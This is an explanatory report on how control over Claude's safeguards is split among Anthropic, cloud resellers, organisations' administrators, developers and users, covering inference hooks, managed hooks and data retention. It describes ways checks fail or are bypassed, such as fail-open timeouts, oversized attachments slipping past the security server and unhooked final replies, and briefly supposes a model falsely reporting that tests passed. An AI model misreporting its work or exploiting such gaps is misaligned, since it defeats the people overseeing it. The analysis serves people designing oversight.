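The provider also decides how long to keep conversations. Many regulated companies wanted zero data retention, under which Anthropic analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and kept the data for 30 days instead. Anthropic's reason was that the most sophisticated misuse is spread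 over many sessions and accounts, so checking requests one at a time misses it. Some regulated companies accepted the reasoning but still couldn't use the models on those terms.

Anthropic then designed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with advice from more than 100 customers. The logs stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations. The service was in public beta by late November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), and its alerts don't include prompts or replies.

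These customers gained control over where the data sits and who follows up on alerts, but not over what the monitoring looks for. The monitoring only flags patterns for people to investigate, so it doesn't enforce anything by itself.

The provider can also read the model's reasoning text and may withhold it. Anthropic offers a beta setting that returns an empty reasoning field, plus short progress updates that the model writes between tool calls. If the model reasoned that no tests had run and then reported that they passed, a check on the full reasoning might reveal the contradiction, but under this setting only Anthropic could run that check.

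### A customer's check inside the provider's service

Anthropic launched inference hooks on 5 August 2026 for Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations. Until then, Anthropic had offered customers inline enforcement only through Claude Code's hooks, which run on the user's machine. An inference hook is much like a plugin, since Anthropic calls outside code at a fixed point and acts on the response from that code. However, the code connects to the provider's service instead of the harness.

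Levi (2026), in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, a review from a security vendor, points out that users can't avoid the check from their own devices because it runs after the request has left those devices. One configuration covers the chat site, Claude Code and Anthropic's other products for the organisation.

The inspection layer doesn't keep data away from Anthropic, which receives each prompt before sending it to the customer's security server. Anthropic explains that if the server denies a prompt, the model never reads it, but on claude.ai the blocked message remains in the stored conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* incorrectly claims that the data in a blocked prompt stays inside the customer's perimeter.

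#### Settings that weaken the check

Only Owners and Primary Owners can configure the hooks; ordinary Admins can't. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the security server has five seconds to answer by default, and Owners can set any limit up to ten seconds. If no valid answer arrives in time, the hooks fail open by default, meaning the request goes through, but an Owner can choose to block it instead.

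Owners can also send only a percentage of requests to the server, exempt some roles, or use "shadow mode", in which the server receives requests but can't block them. If they choose to inspect only selected roles, Owners' own requests aren't inspected.

Let *s* be the share of requests that Anthropic sends to the server, *f* the share of those for which the server fails to answer, and *m* the share of breaches that a working server misses. If the hook fails open, the share of forbidden prompts that reach the model is

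$$1 - s(1 - f)(1 - m)$$

If every request is inspected (*s* = 100%), one inspection in 100 fails (*f* = 1%) and the miss rate is 5% (*m* = 5%), about 6% of violations get through. If an Owner leaves the inspected share at 50% after a trial, about 53% get through. The Owner controls *s*, while *f* and *m* depend on whoever runs the security server, often a separate vendor.

If the server keeps failing, a circuit breaker trips, and Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the failure setting to every request. Anthropic starts testing for recovery ten minutes later. With the default setting, every prompt reaches the model unchecked until a test succeeds or an administrator resets the breaker.

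A working server can still fail on long conversations. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* puts the largest requests at about 10 MB in practice, but nginx, a common web server, rejects anything over 1 MB unless its operator raises the limit. Anthropic treats that rejection as a failure, so with the default settings on both sides, an employee could get a forbidden document past the check by attaching a very long text file to the same conversation.

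#### Blocking without redaction

The security server can only allow or deny a request. In the build-folder example, Claude Code reads the configuration file and includes its contents as a tool result in its next request to Anthropic. The server can find the key in those contents and deny the request before the model reads the key.

The session is then stuck, because every later request contains the same file and a server that checks the whole conversation will deny those requests too. The developer has to rewind to the prompt that first added the file. A PostToolUse hook in Claude Code handles this case better because it can redact the key and let the work continue.

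#### The check on tool calls

In early September, Anthropic's integration guide listed only one event, the check on each request before the model runs. By November, Anthropic had added a second, `tool_call`, which fires after the model writes tool calls and before any of them runs. It is on by default in new configurations, and Owners can turn it off.

This event suits the deletion rule, because the server can read `rm -rf /tmp/build` and refuse it before Claude Code runs the command. But the server's decision applies to all the tool calls in a message. If one message contains calls to delete a folder and run the tests, the server can't stop the deletion without also stopping the tests.

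A denial also ends the response and shows the reason to the user. Claude Code's PreToolUse hook gives the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

The waiting adds up in long sessions. If the developer's request takes twelve passes through the model and all but the last end in tool calls, the server has to check twelve requests to the model and eleven tool calls. At 0.3 seconds each, these 23 checks add about seven seconds.

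#### The final response

Neither event covers the model's final answer. *Claude Inference Hooks*, a blog post by Kelly from another vendor, quotes Anthropic's launch documentation: "response-side enforcement is planned as a later event". In November, Anthropic promised that other event types would follow, without mentioning a response check or giving a date. An Anthropic diagram from the same month marks the final response as "not hooked today".

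When such a check arrives, it may not work immediately. Anthropic tells customers to have their servers return "allow" for any event type they don't recognise, so a server built for today's events would approve every reply until someone updated it.

For now, the server can find a forbidden answer only when the user sends another message, which includes the earlier conversation. By then the user has read the answer, and nothing checks the last answer in a conversation because no message follows it. The `tool_call` event does include any text the model wrote before its tool calls, but Anthropic doesn't take back text it has already delivered.

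Inference hooks therefore can't enforce the rule about JSON or the rule about false test reports. OpenClaw's delivery hooks, which run in the harness, can do more to enforce both. A check inside the provider's service can affect replies only if the provider consults it before sending them.

#### Who is left out

Inference hooks don't cover organisations that use Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. API customers can still hold back replies in their own applications. A company whose staff use claude.ai has nowhere of its own to do this unless it adds a filter in the browser or on its network.

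Some model calls within Claude Enterprise also bypass the check. Calls that Anthropic's hosted code review makes on the customer's behalf never go to the security server, although calls from a review that a developer starts in Claude Code do.

Customers can review activity afterwards through a separate service, the Compliance API. Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers can retrieve prompts, replies, uploaded files and tool calls, while API customers get only a record of activity, without prompts or replies. Only the Primary Owner can switch on the Compliance API for an Enterprise organisation.

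### When a cloud company resells the model

The same Claude model is available through several services, and which company operates the servers depends on the service. Help Net Security reports that for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment. As with Anthropic's own service, the cloud company's staff can't read the conversations.

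The route also affects which features a customer gets. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* for November describe a beta feature that keeps a conversation on the server between requests. They list it as available through Anthropic's API, its platform on Amazon's cloud, its managed service on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry, but not through Bedrock.

A reseller can offer checks that the model's maker doesn't. A Bedrock customer can't use inference hooks but can have Bedrock Guardrails check replies before delivery. The customer configures this filter and Amazon runs it. This gives the customer less freedom in how to judge a reply than an inference hook would, because a hook sends the conversation to a server where the customer can run any code.

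### Hooks that users cannot switch off

Developers can remove their personal hooks from a harness, which is a common objection to hooks. But Claude Code also accepts hooks from managed settings, which an organisation's administrators control.

Hooks from different settings add to one another, so a user's own hooks don't replace managed ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's setting for disabling all hooks disables managed hooks only if an administrator uses it in the managed settings. Administrators can also require a particular plugin, which makes its hooks compulsory.

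A stricter option, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, blocks every hook that doesn't come from managed settings or a required plugin. This stops a downloaded plugin from running unapproved code through its hooks. It also disables checks that developers wrote for themselves, so a developer with a personal hook against `rm -rf` loses that protection unless the administrators supply a similar hook.

Any settings level can define a list of web addresses that hooks are permitted to call. If any level does, Claude Code runs a hook that calls a web address only if that address is on the combined list. The restriction also applies to managed hooks. Read literally, this means a user could stop a managed hook by defining a list that omits its address. An administrator can guard against that by adding the address to a list in the managed settings.

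Managed hooks still have the other limits of Claude Code's hooks, and some still fail open. An employee might also use a different coding tool, where the hook doesn't exist. Inference hooks cover Anthropic's other products if the employee uses the company's account, but they don't cover personal accounts, competitors' chat services or models running on a laptop. For those, the company has to control which software and accounts its staff can use.

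### Who writes a rule and how firmly it holds

Managed hooks and personal instruction files fit a wider pattern. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, and found that how firmly a system enforces a policy varies with who wrote it. End users mostly write rules in ordinary language, which the model is supposed to follow. Developers and administrators write configuration files or code, which a separate program applies. By the survey's count, 5 of 14 policy layers in products depend on the model's compliance.

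The survey's examples suggest that the form of a rule matters at least as much as who writes it. The survey lists four policy layers that end users write. Two of them, Claude Code's instruction file and Cursor's rules files, depend on the model to follow them. Ordinary code enforces the other two, a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and permission flags in GitHub's command-line agent. So an end user can write a rule that code enforces when the product provides a fixed format for it.

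The numbers are small, and one researcher classified most of the material while a second made spot checks. The evidence on products also comes from public documents, which may leave out internal mechanisms. Still, the pattern helps explain why the sceptics' claim is so common, since people who have only written rules in an instruction file have used only the weakest kind of enforcement.

End users' one strong power is to refuse an action. Of the 21 products, 15 can ask the user to approve individual operations. But a single coding task can produce dozens of requests, and users who tire of them may click "always allow". That permission lasts, and the survey found only two products with any way to narrow an agent's permissions again.

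### The parties compared

The table describes Claude in late 2026. "Administrators" covers several roles, and only Owners can configure inference hooks.

| Party | Can set | Can see | Can switch off |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Provider | Weights, training, built-in safeguards, data retention, which hooks exist | On its own servers, everything the model reads, computes and writes, though its staff may have no access | Its safeguards, any hook it offers, and access to the model |
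| Cloud reseller | Its own filters; it runs the misuse monitoring on some routes | Requests and replies on its servers, with similar limits on staff | Its own filters and its sale of the model |
| Organisation's administrators | Inference hooks, managed settings, exempt roles | Enterprise: conversations, files and tool calls. API: activity records | Inference hooks and employees' own hooks, but not the provider's safeguards |
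| Developer | System prompt, schemas and tools; in their own application, also what users see | Requests, replies, and any reasoning text the provider returns | Their own checks, but not managed hooks |
| End user | Prompts, personal instructions, personal hooks, approval of actions | Their own conversation | Their personal hooks, but not managed hooks |

The same person can appear in several rows. A developer who builds an application on Anthropic's API may also be the organisation's administrator and the application's only user. In that case, the developer controls everything except what the provider controls.

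### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Other large providers divided control differently when Levi compared their business products in August 2026. Google's Model Armor screens traffic to Gemini Enterprise, and Microsoft's Purview can block prompts to Copilot that contain sensitive data. In both cases the customer configures a filter that the provider runs. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Enterprise customers no inline control, only an export of activity after the fact. Levi knew of no other leading provider that let a customer's own server decide whether a request could proceed. He works for a company with an interest in such products, and these features change within months.

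Microsoft also offers a hook closer to the response in its Azure SRE Agent, a hosted agent that helps keep cloud services running. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* lists one hook that can allow or deny a tool call and another that fires when the agent is about to return its final response, which customers can use for validation. So a provider can give customers a hook at that point. How well it protects the reader depends on whether the service has already streamed the text.

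Developers who call the models directly get different controls. In 2025, Azure customers could adjust how severe content had to be before Microsoft's filter blocked it, but they needed approval to turn the filter off. Google let developers relax its Gemini filters for several kinds of harm, but not its protections for children. OpenAI left the blocking to the developer's application.

All three companies also sold fine-tuning for some of their models in 2025. In fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the provider trains a version of the model on them. This gives the customer some influence over the weights, but the provider keeps them and decides which models can be fine-tuned and which examples to accept.

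In 2025, OpenAI and Google still usually returned summaries of their leading hosted models' reasoning instead of the full text. Customers could run checks on a summary, but the provider's model determined what it included.

### Models with public weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The operator then controls every layer and can install a logits processor in vLLM, attach a probe to the activations, read all the reasoning text, retrain the model, and hold back replies before delivery. For this operator, whether a rule needs the inference layer is a purely technical question, since no other company has to give permission.

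The operator can use the same freedom to remove protections, for example by steering the model to stop refusing requests. The model's original developer can't switch a safeguard back on in a copy that someone else runs. A company that wants safeguards like Anthropic's classifiers also has to build or find them, then pay to run them.

People who use a model with public weights through someone else's service can't inspect or change the copy on that company's servers, so they have no more control over it than users of any other hosted model. But they can switch to a copy they run themselves, which Claude's users can't do.

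### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, assigns legal duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

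A company that builds an application on the model and sells it under its own name is the application's provider and has its own duties. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Once the rules for these uses take effect, the application's provider will have to manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the application will have to follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee it.

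The company that sells a recruitment tool can't pass these duties to the model's provider just because it lacks access to the weights. If the tool must never reject an applicant without human review, the company can put that check in the application, where the rejection would take effect.
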